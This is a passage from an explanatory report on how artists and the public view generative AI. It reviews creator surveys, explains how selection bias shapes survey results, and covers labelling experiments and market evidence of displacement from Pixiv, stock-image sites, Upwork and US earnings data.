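The largest surveys of creators come from Japan. In May 2023, nearly 27,000 illustrators, photographers, writers and others answered an online industry survey, and 58.5% were concerned about losing their jobs, The Japan Times (2023) reported. In October 2025, the Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 responses, 54.2% of them from illustrators. According to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*, 88.6% agreed that generative AI threatens their livelihood, and 65.3% agreed strongly. The Decoder adds that 62.9% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to.

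The 58.5% and 88.6% results, from two years apart, are not directly comparable because the first question was about losing a job and the second about a threat to livelihood, which covers falling fees and much else. A much smaller poll suggests that fear of harm is more widespread than actual harm so far. When the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators in spring 2026, 22% said generative AI had lowered their income over the past year (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*).

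The 17 Chinese digital painters whose interviews appear earlier also filled in a questionnaire every year. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average agreement that they felt positive about using generative AI in creative work was 1.2 in 2022, 5.1 in 2023, 8.1 in 2024 and 7.6 in 2025, according to *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*. Newcomers cannot have caused the change, because nobody joined the group after the first year. The few people who dropped out cannot explain it either, because the 2022 average was so low that almost everyone must have been negative then.

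Seventeen people are too few to represent China as a whole, and their ratings overstate how happy they are with the tools. The painters' worry that AI would reduce demand for art also fell sharply after 2022 and stayed low. Yet in the interviews, their concerns about copyright and the insecurity of creative work grew more pronounced as the tools spread. People seem able to rate a tool as useful while worrying about its effect on their trade, or perhaps they rate it highly because they no longer feel they have a choice.

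### How 99% and 86% can both be reported

Creative Bloq also remarked on the "widely divergent findings" of two surveys, one in which 3D artists shunned AI generators and another by Envato, which sells stock material to designers.

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Jiang and colleagues asked artists how they felt about generative AI, Adobe asked whether AI had been positive for their work, and GDC asked about its impact on the games industry. An illustrator could hate how developers built the tools and think they are ruining games, yet find one useful for removing backgrounds. She would count as a critic in the Jiang and GDC surveys and as a satisfied user in Adobe's.

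Surveys also differ in whom they count as artists. NORC, a survey organisation, counted anyone with a dedicated professionalised practice, however they earned their living, and found that 18% of American adults qualified as artists or "culture bearers" (ICPSR's *National Survey of Artists reveals full extent of America's creative workforce* (2025)). Adobe included photographers, video makers and content creators. But the mix of jobs explains only a little of the gap in attitudes. Among Adobe's American illustrators, 42% were excited about AI and only 25% were sceptical or against it, while almost all of Jiang's respondents, many of them also illustrators, disliked it.

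Selection bias remains, and a made-up example shows how strong it can be. Suppose a country has 1,000 illustrators, of whom 600 dislike generative AI and 400 do not.

A survey can overstate opposition to generative AI when artists who dislike it are more likely to respond. For example, a researcher might post a survey about AI's effect on artists' jobs in chat groups with 1,000 members, 600 of whom dislike generative AI. If 30% of those 600 respond but only 2% of the other 400 do, the survey gets 180 responses from artists who dislike it and 8 from the rest. The researcher would then correctly report that 96% of respondents dislike generative AI, although only 60% of the group members do.

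A software company then invites the same 1,000 people to a survey through its newsletter. Many of the critics have cancelled their subscriptions or delete its emails, so only 5% of them (30 people) reply. Of the others, 30% (120 people) reply. The company reports, also truthfully, that only 30 of 150 respondents, or 20%, dislike generative AI.

Neither survey comes close to the correct figure of 60%, and a bigger sample would not help. With 100,000 illustrators and the same response rates, the researcher would get 18,800 replies and the result would still be 96%. For the same reason, 24,991 Japanese answers are not automatically better evidence than 459 American ones. The margin of error that GDC gives, plus or minus 3 points, covers chance variation in a random sample but not differences between people who answer such surveys and people who don't.

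The odds among respondents equal the odds in the population multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates. The population odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, so the odds among respondents to the researcher's survey are 1.5 × (30 ÷ 2) = 22.5, which is the same as 180 to 8.

The rule also works backwards. A result of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If 60% of all professional visual artists disliked generative AI, critics would have to be 66 times as likely as everybody else to see and complete Jiang's survey. If the true share were 90%, they would have to be only 11 times as likely. A ratio of 66 is high even for a link passed around among friends, so dislike is probably the majority view among professional visual artists of the kind the survey could reach, though the exact share can't be worked out from these data.

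Respondents may also misreport their AI use. Some of Jiang's respondents said art directors blacklist illustrators caught using AI, and one of GDC's respondents told nobody about using it, for fear of a backlash. Some users will therefore answer "never", which would make the reported 85% who never use AI at work somewhat too high. Employees whose bosses promote AI have an incentive to overstate their use.

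### Differences by art form, job and seniority

Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys, because the respondents all answered the same questions and were recruited in much the same way. Several within-survey comparisons point in the same direction.

Illustrators are warier of AI than designers, photographers and video makers. In Adobe's American figures, 42% of illustrators and other artists were excited about AI, compared with 54% of graphic designers and about 51% of photographers and video makers. Creative Bloq noted similar caution among the illustrators and other visual artists in the arts graduates' project. Attitudes also vary by country, with half of American creative professionals excited, compared with 36% in Britain and 30% in Japan. British video professionals were the most resistant group in Adobe's data, with 40% sceptical or against.

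In the games industry, artists, designers and programmers disapprove of generative AI more than executives and business staff do. The share with a negative view was 64% in visual and technical arts, 63% in design and narrative, and 59% in programming. Executives and people in business operations were the most positive, though only 19% of them thought AI was good for the industry. In upper management, 47% used the tools, compared with 29% in lower ranks. Among Jiang's respondents, those whose superiors encouraged AI tended to have formal jobs in companies, while those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers or did client-facing work. One art director thought that only the chief executive and the layer of management just below seemed to like it.

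In several surveys, younger creators were less keen on generative AI than older ones. In Adobe's American figures, 39% of professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited, against 54% of those aged 25 to 34. In Uppbeat's survey, 16- to 24-year-olds were the least likely to use AI tools, and in 2023 Lovato and colleagues found that artists under 30 were more likely than others to see a threat. GDC surveyed only about 50 students, but 57% of them called the impact on games negative. The surveys have different biases but similar results, so the pattern is probably real.

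One explanation is that AI threatens entry-level work first. Another is that beginners want to learn by doing. Some 18- to 24-year-olds in Adobe's survey said they resisted AI because they grow by making and fixing their own mistakes.

The pattern does not hold at every career stage, though. In Adobe's data, excitement rose from 39% among professionals with one or two years' experience to 54% among those with six to nine years, then fell to 49% after ten. The "deliberate skeptics" were the oldest of the four groups, and nearly half had more than ten years' experience. Adobe's figures cannot establish why, but people in the middle may have steady clients and see AI as a way to get through more work, while the newest are not yet established and the oldest have put the most into skills that AI might devalue.

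Artists who earn money from their work are not reliably more hostile to AI. In 2025 the Chinese professionals rated AI at nearly 8 out of 10, and the hobbyists rated it at about 6. Among Adobe's American creators, 62.5% of those who earned income from their content were excited about AI, compared with 57.8% of creators overall. Professionals have more to lose from AI, but it may also help them meet deadlines, and the surveys may miss those who have already lost their livelihoods.

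### Consent to training

On training data, the surveys that disagree about nearly everything else give similar answers.

| Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Artists, mostly American, 2023 (Lovato and colleagues) | Developers should have to disclose in detail the art they train on | 80% |
| Japanese creators, 2023 (The Japan Times) | Worried about copyright infringement | 93.8% |
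| Writing professionals, 2025 (Gotham Ghostwriters) | Concerned about training on copyrighted text without permission | 81% |
| British songwriters and composers, published 2026 (Complete Music Update) | AI companies should be more transparent about how their models generate music | 92% |
| "Pragmatic middle", 2026 (Adobe) | AI should not train on artists' work without consent | 92% |
| "Deliberate skeptics", 2026 (Adobe) | The same statement | 97% |

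The Adobe rows are the most persuasive because the survey's sample probably leans towards people who get on with AI, and the company would gain nothing from exaggerating their complaints. Yet almost everyone in its largest group objected to training without consent, even though most of that group used AI at least weekly. Similarly, the Chinese painters' belief that copyright and authorship need clarifying rose from 7.8 out of 10 in 2021 to 9.6 in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, while most of their other worries faded.

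Agreeing with a statement is easy, and few people would tell an interviewer that companies should take artists' work without asking. In Adobe's American data, the share who agreed strongly was much lower, ranging from 48% of illustrators to 32% of video professionals. Many of those who agree also keep using tools whose makers never asked permission.

Lovato and colleagues also asked artists what compensation they would consider fair for training on their work. The most popular answer, chosen by 23%, was that they did not need to profit themselves but did not want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 18% would donate their work, while only 12% chose a flat fee and 11% a share of the model maker's profits. About 9% were not comfortable with any of the options. Most of the artists surveyed would therefore accept training on some terms, and they often cared more about who would make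 money from it than about how much they would receive.

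## Surveys and experiments with the public

Most people outside the arts agree with artists that AI work should be labelled and that developers should ask permission before training on creative work. They are more divided about AI art itself. Experiments suggest that people who say they prefer human work often fail to recognise it and may not pay more for it.

### Opinions of AI-made art and music

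*People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, by Béchard and Kreiman, reports a survey for the magazine Scientific American of 150 Americans recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant named a favourite work of art, then said how they would feel if they learned that AI had created it with no human involvement. Just over 62% said they would like the work less, 32% said they would feel the same and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

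Another question was whether people who use AI to make art should count as artists. Only 13% said yes, 31% said no and 13% were unsure. The most common answer, at 42%, was that they should count only if they give the AI significant guidance. The result can look favorable or unfavorable to AI users, since 55% would call at least some of them artists, but 73% would not give the title to someone who types a short prompt and posts the output unchanged.

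A sample of 150 paid volunteers is small, and the question about a favourite work is extreme, since people answered it with *The Catcher in the Rye* or the Beatles in mind. In June 2025 Pew asked a milder version of 5,023 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. According to Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 49% would like a painting they had enjoyed less after finding out that AI made it, while 48% would not change their view. For a song, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their view. This is the best available estimate for Americans, and it is far below the near-unanimous dislike among the illustrators whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed.

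Young people were the most negative. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. The gap for songs was about as wide (53% compared with 26%). Younger creators were also less favorable toward AI than older ones in several surveys.

Attitudes to AI music seem to be getting worse. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net sentiment among American consumers, as measured by the entertainment data company Luminate, fell from -13% to -20% between May and November 2025. About a third were indifferent. In Germany, half of those polled in 2026 thought they had heard a fully AI-generated song, up from 36% a year before, but the share who expected such music to become popular fell from 46% to 33%, according to Schwarzkopp's *Deezer-Studie* (2026).

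People object less when AI helps a human than when it replaces one. In the German poll, 54% rejected a favourite act releasing a whole song with little human involvement, while 43% accepted AI in production work such as mixing. Three in four US adults told Gallup it was acceptable for businesses to use AI to help staff brainstorm or draft advertisements, but people were less accepting of AI that replaces real people's images and voices. Among Britons who had seen AI-generated actors in advertisements, 76% disliked them (YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads*).

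### Labels and permission

Polls find high support for labelling AI-generated content. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 80% agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labelled. Deezer promotes itself as the service that tags such music, so it had a motive to ask, but pollsters without that motive get similar answers. Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) reports that 86% of nearly 10,000 people in seven markets wanted disclosure of AI-generated content in general. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* reports that 72% of respondents said companies should always disclose AI use in media, 21% said they should do so only when the use was major, and 7% said disclosure was unnecessary.

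Poll answers about AI training depend much more on the question. In a poll of 1,524 adults commissioned by Australia's record industry association, 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use creative work, and 9% wanted to remove it (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*). Support for keeping the rule was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group. The association published the result as *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*.

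In Britain, the technology trade body CCIA asked about allowing AI models to "learn from online content". Supporters outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among people who use AI (Advanced Television). The question did not mention artists, copyright or permission, whereas the Australian question was about all three and let unsure respondents side with the existing law. When YouGov (2024) asked 12,841 Americans about training on the open internet, "which includes large amounts of copyrighted data", no answer got more than 44%.

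Someone who doesn't mind software reading web pages in general but wants songwriters to have a say could consistently give both the Australian and the British majority answers. The safest interpretation is that most people favour requiring permission when reminded whose work is at stake, and that many have not otherwise thought about it.

Campaigners sometimes cite a more dramatic figure from the British government's early 2025 consultation on AI and copyright, in which only 3% of about 10,000 responses backed the government's preferred plan. Over 88% wanted developers to get explicit permission. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* presented this in its headline as the view of "the public". But most people who reply to a copyright consultation have a stake in copyright, so the 3% figure has the same selection bias as a survey passed around among illustrators.

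### The same work under two labels

People who answer Pew's question are predicting their own reaction. Experimenters can observe that reaction by showing people the same work under different labels. In *Where does the bias begin*, 65 participants rated pairs of AI-generated paintings, with one painting in each pair labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. The researchers swapped the labels for another group of participants, so that each painting appeared equally often under both labels and differences in quality between the paintings could not favour either label.

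De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments on AI labels published between January 2017 and September 2024. On average, the labels lowered people's ratings. The effect was moderate for judgments about meaning, such as how profound or creative a work was or how much skill it took, and small for beauty, liking and basic visual qualities such as colour. Results varied widely between studies, and the bias was stronger online than in laboratories and galleries.

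Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written. Half believed it was by the acclaimed author Jason Brown, and half knew that ChatGPT had written it. Those who knew rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on average. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who knew about ChatGPT would give the lower score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference.

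Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They analysed ratings from 254 people, each of whom read one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude, credited to "J. Taylor", to Claude or to nobody. Average scores out of seven were 4.72 for the human label, 4.52 for the AI label and 4.37 for no label, differences that could easily be due to chance. But with only about 80 readers per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a penalty as large as Abel and Johnson's.

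Readers guessed that the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor and about six when it was credited to Claude. Those who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. People who already disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but AI enthusiasts were not, which may be why the average effect was so small.

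De Rooij's results conflict with Pew's on age. Older participants penalised AI art more in the experiments, but young people expected to like it less in Pew's survey. Young people may overestimate how much they would dislike it, or they may have turned against AI art since the experiments, which were all published by September 2024. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Rooij's suggestion that resistance may be "transitional rather than permanent", as it was with photography. That seems less likely if people under 30 are now the most hostile.

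De Rooij also warned that many experiments present AI as an independent artist. This framing probably exaggerates the penalty for artists who use AI as one tool among several, a practice that many of Béchard and Kreiman's respondents accepted.

### When nobody labels the work

In late 2024 a popular blog posted 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI, and invited readers to say which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants. On average they got 60.6% right, when guessing would have given 50%. They mistook AI pictures for human work 42% of the time.

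Participants also named a favourite picture and rated AI art from 1 to 5. Of those who gave AI art the lowest rating, 47% had chosen an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those who gave it the highest. Among participants with an AI-made favourite, 80% of those who gave the lowest rating believed a human had made the picture, compared with 56% of those who gave the highest.

People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after the researchers adjusted for how human-made it looked to other participants. People may treat their own pleasure as evidence of a human maker, or they may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose a favourite after judging all the pictures.

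The participants were readers of one blog, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious faults such as mangled hands, which limits how far the 60.6% applies elsewhere. The same test would probably be harder today because image generators have improved since 2024.

Deezer ran a similar test with music. Its 9,000 respondents heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and 97% failed to identify which were which. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would make at least one mistake 87.5% of the time. If a single mistake counted as failure, listeners did worse than chance, which suggests that something about these tracks misled them. Three songs are too few to show how well people can identify AI music in general. Of the respondents, 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell the difference.

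### What people pay for, play and make

Abel and Johnson also stopped the story halfway and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would pay to read the ending, and how many minutes of dull typing they would do for it. The computer then drew a price at random, and only readers who had offered at least that much got the ending, at the drawn price. Because their offers did not affect the price, readers had no reason to understate them.

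Readers rated the AI-labelled story lower but offered almost the same amount for it. The average offer was roughly 18 cents in both groups, with a difference of 0.2 cents. They also spent about as long reading it. After making their offers, 36.6% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even these people had offered no less when they believed the author was ChatGPT.

The stakes were tiny, the choice was private, and people halfway through a story want to know how it ends. People buying a novel in a shop, or a portrait as a wedding present, may care more about who made it. Still, this is direct evidence that people can think less of a work and be willing to pay just as much for it.

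AI-generated music gets very little listening on streaming services, though not necessarily because listeners reject it. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reports that a third of new music uploads are synthetic but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. Deezer's figures for 2025 were similar, and it judged up to 70% of the streams of AI tracks fraudulent, so real people's plays of those tracks may have made up as little as 0.15% of all listening. But Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its playlists and automatic recommendations, and any new song by an unknown act has to compete with decades of famous recordings.

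Listeners' stated intentions are also a poor guide. In 2025, 66% of Deezer's streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip one without listening, so at least 6% said both. Schwarzkopp reports that by November 2026 the figures were 61% and 43%, so curiosity had fallen a little.

In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 Americans, 31% had used AI to create or edit images, 26% would consider it and 37% would not. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, yet more of them expect AI to harm them than to help them (Pew Research Center, 2026). Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, describes a survey in which half of respondents would publish such work without disclosing it, although they thought other people should.

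### Why people use what they disapprove of

The simplest explanation is that people often don't know when something was made with AI. Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* that uploaders had labelled about a third of the AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks as human-made. Listeners who want to avoid AI songs would not know to skip those. In other cases, the audience doesn't decide whether AI is used. Britons who dislike AI actors don't choose the cast, and most people would not switch toothpaste brands because an advertisement used AI.

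The critics and the users are also partly different people. If 37% of Americans refuse to make AI images and 31% already make them, polls can show widespread disapproval even while tens of millions of people use the tools. An illustrator can lose a lot of work to that 31%, especially if that group includes the people who commission illustrations.

Some people support restrictions on generative AI and still use it, and they are not necessarily hypocrites. Someone may think the law should require companies to get permission for training and still use an image generator for a birthday card, because one person's refusal changes nothing while a law would bind every company. For the same reason, people support taxes they would not pay voluntarily.

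This makes public support more useful to artists in politics than in the market. Large majorities in several countries support labelling, and also support requiring permission when the question mentions creative work. But respondents were not asked to weigh these rules against drawbacks such as more expensive or weaker AI tools, and a 78% majority that never considers copyright when voting may not influence a government.

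Artists whose buyers know them are better placed. An AI label most reduces how much meaning and skill people see in a work, and these qualities matter a lot to someone buying a print from its maker at a fair but less to a company that needs a picture for a newsletter. Labels would help sympathetic buyers avoid AI work, and conventions and shops that ban it make that choice for them. But Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 recruits, who could not correctly say who had written the story even though the author line was directly above it. A small tag on a streaming app could be even easier to miss.

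## Market and employment data: are artists being displaced

If buyers cannot recognise AI art, or do not mind it, artists may lose paid work even where most people say they prefer human art. Many artists think this is already happening, and much of the opposition is based on that belief. The figures people quote to support it may be measurements, artists' own reports or forecasts, and headlines often mix them up.

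Illustrators, photographers and writers who compete directly with AI-generated work online have lost sales, commissions or viewers since 2022. But earnings across American artistic occupations as a whole had not visibly fallen by the end of 2024.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv, the world's largest site for anime- and manga-style art, has more than 100 million registered users. NovelAI launched its anime image generator on 3 October 2022, and by November AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, according to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026). A comic has to keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel, which the generator could not do reliably. For example, entering the same prompt twice produced a guitar with different fittings and a shirt with different buttons.

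This gap made a difference-in-differences comparison possible. Kim and colleagues tracked monthly uploads until March 2023 by the 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch. In the eight months before the launch, the two groups' posting had risen and fallen together. The researchers adjusted for each person's usual rate of posting and for each franchise's popularity in each month, so that events such as a new Naruto series would not distort the result. Fewer than 0.5% of the established creators switched to posting mostly AI pictures, so the results describe people who kept drawing.

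After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The average illustrator had posted about 1.6 pictures a month, so the drop is roughly one picture every six months. The most productive 1%, who had posted more than ten pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more. The researchers speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches or finishing touches, which Pixiv's AI label would miss.

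Commercial illustrators, meaning those who mostly linked their posts to shops or paid subscriptions, cut uploads by 14.3% relative to commercial comic artists, against 9.4% for other illustrators. People with income at stake may well have reacted more strongly, but this difference is less solid than it looks, because some of the 14.3% reflects commercial comic artists posting more. They raised their posting by about 12% relative to other comic artists. Measured against those other comic artists, commercial illustrators were down by only about 4%.

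Viewers' attention fell much further than uploads. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and illustrations received 28% to 32% fewer new bookmarks a month than if they had kept pace with comics. Illustrators on Pixiv earn money when viewers subscribe, commission work or buy art books, so fewer bookmarks probably mean less income later.

Kim and colleagues also compared franchises by dividing each one's monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by its monthly number of all illustrations before it. The video game Genshin Impact had one of the highest ratios, at over 0.5, while the manga Jujutsu Kaisen had almost no AI illustrations. Their estimates imply that a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks and about 7% more of its uploads than a franchise with a ratio of zero. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance. The link with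 uploads is weaker, and chance alone would produce one at least as strong about one time in 13 (p = 0.075).

These results are evidence of crowding out, in which people post less because AI output takes their audience, and not only of protest. Artists who stopped posting to keep their work from scrapers would have no reason to care whether a franchise was full of AI pictures. The most exposed illustrators spread their work over more franchises and used fewer of the tags that AI users favoured, which makes sense for someone looking for viewers but does not hide pictures from scrapers. Some illustrators may still have left in protest, since NovelAI's model was trained on reposts of their work.

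The comparison also depends on comic artists being unaffected by AI. If AI hurt them too, the true loss is larger than 10.1%. If viewers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, the true loss is smaller. The data cover only six months with an early generator, and Kim and colleagues had no data on artists' income or what they posted on other sites. Studies of DeviantArt, Lofter and Unsplash also found that posting fell, in some cases by more.

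### Sellers of stock pictures

Stock-image sites sell pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, so their records show purchases, not just attention. In December 2022, one of the largest sites began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but kept them out of some markets, such as pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the markets that opened to AI with those that stayed closed. Because the site charges the same for every picture, falling prices cannot hide or explain a change in sales.

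*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that total sales rose by 82% while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%, and their output by 15%. Some of those artists may have switched to AI rather than left.

By a rough calculation, about a quarter of AI image sales replaced sales of human-made images, and the rest were new. For every 100 images that would have sold without AI, all of them human-made, about 182 sell with it, of which 72 are human-made and 110 are AI-made. The market grew, as defenders of AI say, but human artists still lost 28 sales. Buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images, though, so 82% more sales need not mean 82% more money.

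The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The 2025 version of the study estimated a 39% rise in total sales, less than half the later figure, and a 23% fall in artists working without AI, close to the later figure.

AI did the most damage in small, specialised markets, where Goldberg and Lam found production shifting almost entirely to AI. Pictures of people were less affected. Sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and the researchers think this requirement helped photographers of real people distinguish their work.

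### Freelance commissions

Interviews tend to miss commissions that clients never offered. Records from freelance platforms can reveal such losses because they include the job postings.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms. They compared freelancers in exposed work, such as copyediting, with those in work that the early AI tools hardly affected, such as video editing. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that after ChatGPT's release, exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer new contracts each month and earned about 5% less. Contracts and earnings fell by the same amounts for graphic designers and similar workers after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney launched. The declines were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after each launch.

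Other researchers found bigger falls in postings. Demirci and colleagues, as summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found 17% fewer postings for image creation, and 21% fewer for automatable writing and coding jobs compared with more manual work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling jobs. These results are compatible with the 2% fall in contracts because some freelancers leave when work declines. Those who remain share the work that is left, so their average loss understates the total loss.

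The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork staff. Both companies would like to show that AI and freelancing are compatible. The table shows each kind of work as a share of all Upwork postings, based on the report's figures. The 2025 shares are calculated from the changes it reports.

| Kind of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
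|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Video and animation make up a larger share of Upwork postings than before, but workers in those fields may not have more jobs, because total postings on the platform fell between early 2023 and early 2025. Content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as the total.

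Chin and colleagues also compared Upwork postings with what people do in ChatGPT. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, more than five times their share of Upwork postings, but many of the people in those conversations would never have hired an illustrator. For 43 of 63 kinds of work, the share of Upwork postings fell if people often used ChatGPT for that work and rose if they did not. Another 14 lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them, so AI cannot be the only cause of change.

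Jobs that involved AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other jobs of the same kind posted in the same month. The higher budgets benefit freelancers who can do this work, but many of the jobs require a finished video or a marketing campaign, which an illustrator may not be able to offer.

Freelancers' reports point in the same direction as these figures. Of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 16 said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. A graphic designer said AI now took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that once took three to five days. The interviews cannot show how much work any of them lost.

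### Artists' jobs and pay across the United States

National statistics cover the many artists who never use Upwork or Pixiv. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses federal data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. An occupation's exposure score estimates the share of its tasks that a language model could do or help with. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

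After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the earnings of composers and animators did not fall behind those of actors and dancers, whose work is less exposed to AI. A gap would be expected if AI had cut artists' pay. The estimated effects on earnings were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. In household survey data, which include the self-employed, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but the gain faded in 2024.

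Some estimates show weaker employment growth in 2023 in the more exposed occupations, while others do not. The pandemic makes these estimates harder to interpret, because theatres and dance companies were probably still rehiring. A recovery in jobs for actors and dancers would make jobs for composers and animators look weak by comparison even if AI had no effect.

Makridis concludes that AI changed artists' tasks before it cost them jobs. About one in four artists told Gallup they used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers generally, and they mostly used it for ideas and small tasks rather than finished work. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Makridis calling the findings "somewhat positive", with a warning that they are statistically uncertain and cover only the technology's early days.

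The study is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but weaker evidence that illustrators were safe. Its exposure scores measure overlap with language models, while illustrators compete mainly with image generators. Average pay also excludes people who leave the field, so if the worst-paid illustrators find other jobs, the average rises even if nobody gets a raise.

Working hours in exposed occupations rose from 2022 and stayed high through 2024, even after the gain in earnings had faded, so some of these artists may have been earning less per hour. One of the Chinese painters interviewed by Meng and colleagues reported having to deliver several times as many drawings for almost the same pay.

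The Makridis and Pixiv studies are consistent with each other. People who sell single pictures online compete directly with generators, but they are a small part of a group that also includes art directors, musicians and dancers.

### Layoffs with other causes

In *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) found that employment in American film, music, publishing and broadcasting fell after late 2022 while average employment in other industries rose. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline, although it looks like displacement. The American screenwriters' strike stopped much film and television production for 148 days in 2023, and the publishing figures include software companies, many of which laid off staff for other reasons. The data also exclude freelancers, who are probably the most exposed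 to displacement.

Job losses in the games industry are especially hard to interpret. Studios have cut many thousands of jobs since 2023, after hiring heavily during the pandemic, when people stuck at home bought more games. Rising interest rates also made it more expensive to fund games that take years to develop. A concept artist who lost a job in 2024 might blame AI, and a manager might agree because that sounds more forward-looking than admitting to overhiring.

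Only about 7% of respondents to the Game Developers Conference survey were generating game assets with AI (19% of the 36% who used it at work). That is too few for AI art in finished games to explain layoffs on this scale. Studios could still have cut concept artists because of AI, since far more people used it for brainstorming, which is part of a concept artist's job. A better test would be whether concept artists lost jobs faster than programmers or testers at the same studios. Without that comparison, the layoffs are evidence of a bad job market but only weak evidence that AI is displacing artists.

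The platform studies handle this problem better because they have comparison groups. Their results could still be wrong if something else affected only the exposed group, such as buyers coming to prefer photographs to drawings. But the effects appeared soon after the launches, on several platforms and with different comparison groups, so a single coincidence is unlikely to explain them all.

### Translators and voice actors

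Translators' losses are among the better documented. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell sharply on a freelance platform, especially for short jobs. According to *AI and jobs*, translators' earnings fell while their prices hardly changed, so they seem to have lost work rather than cut their rates. Web developers, by contrast, completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT appeared. Machine translation was already good before 2022, so some of the decline may have begun with older tools such as Google Translate.

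The evidence on voice actors is mostly testimony. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year interviewing voice actors, screenwriters, authors and visual artists, and described a perilous moment for creative work. Makridis's low score for actors is a poor guide to voice actors' risk, because it reflects what language models can do, not how well software can copy a voice. Estimating displacement would require something like the Upwork data for voice jobs, with a comparison group.

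### Musicians, and the forecasts

The music industry's income is still growing. Recorded music in the United States brought in $6 billion in the first half of 2026, up 6.9% on a year earlier, according to the RIAA (2026), the record companies' trade body. Royalties that societies around the world collect for songwriters and other creators reached a record €13.97 billion in 2024, up 6.6%, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports a further rise of about 11%, helped by a one-off boost from the American body that collects streaming royalties. These totals can rise while many musicians earn less, because they include the income of stars and companies with large back catalogues.

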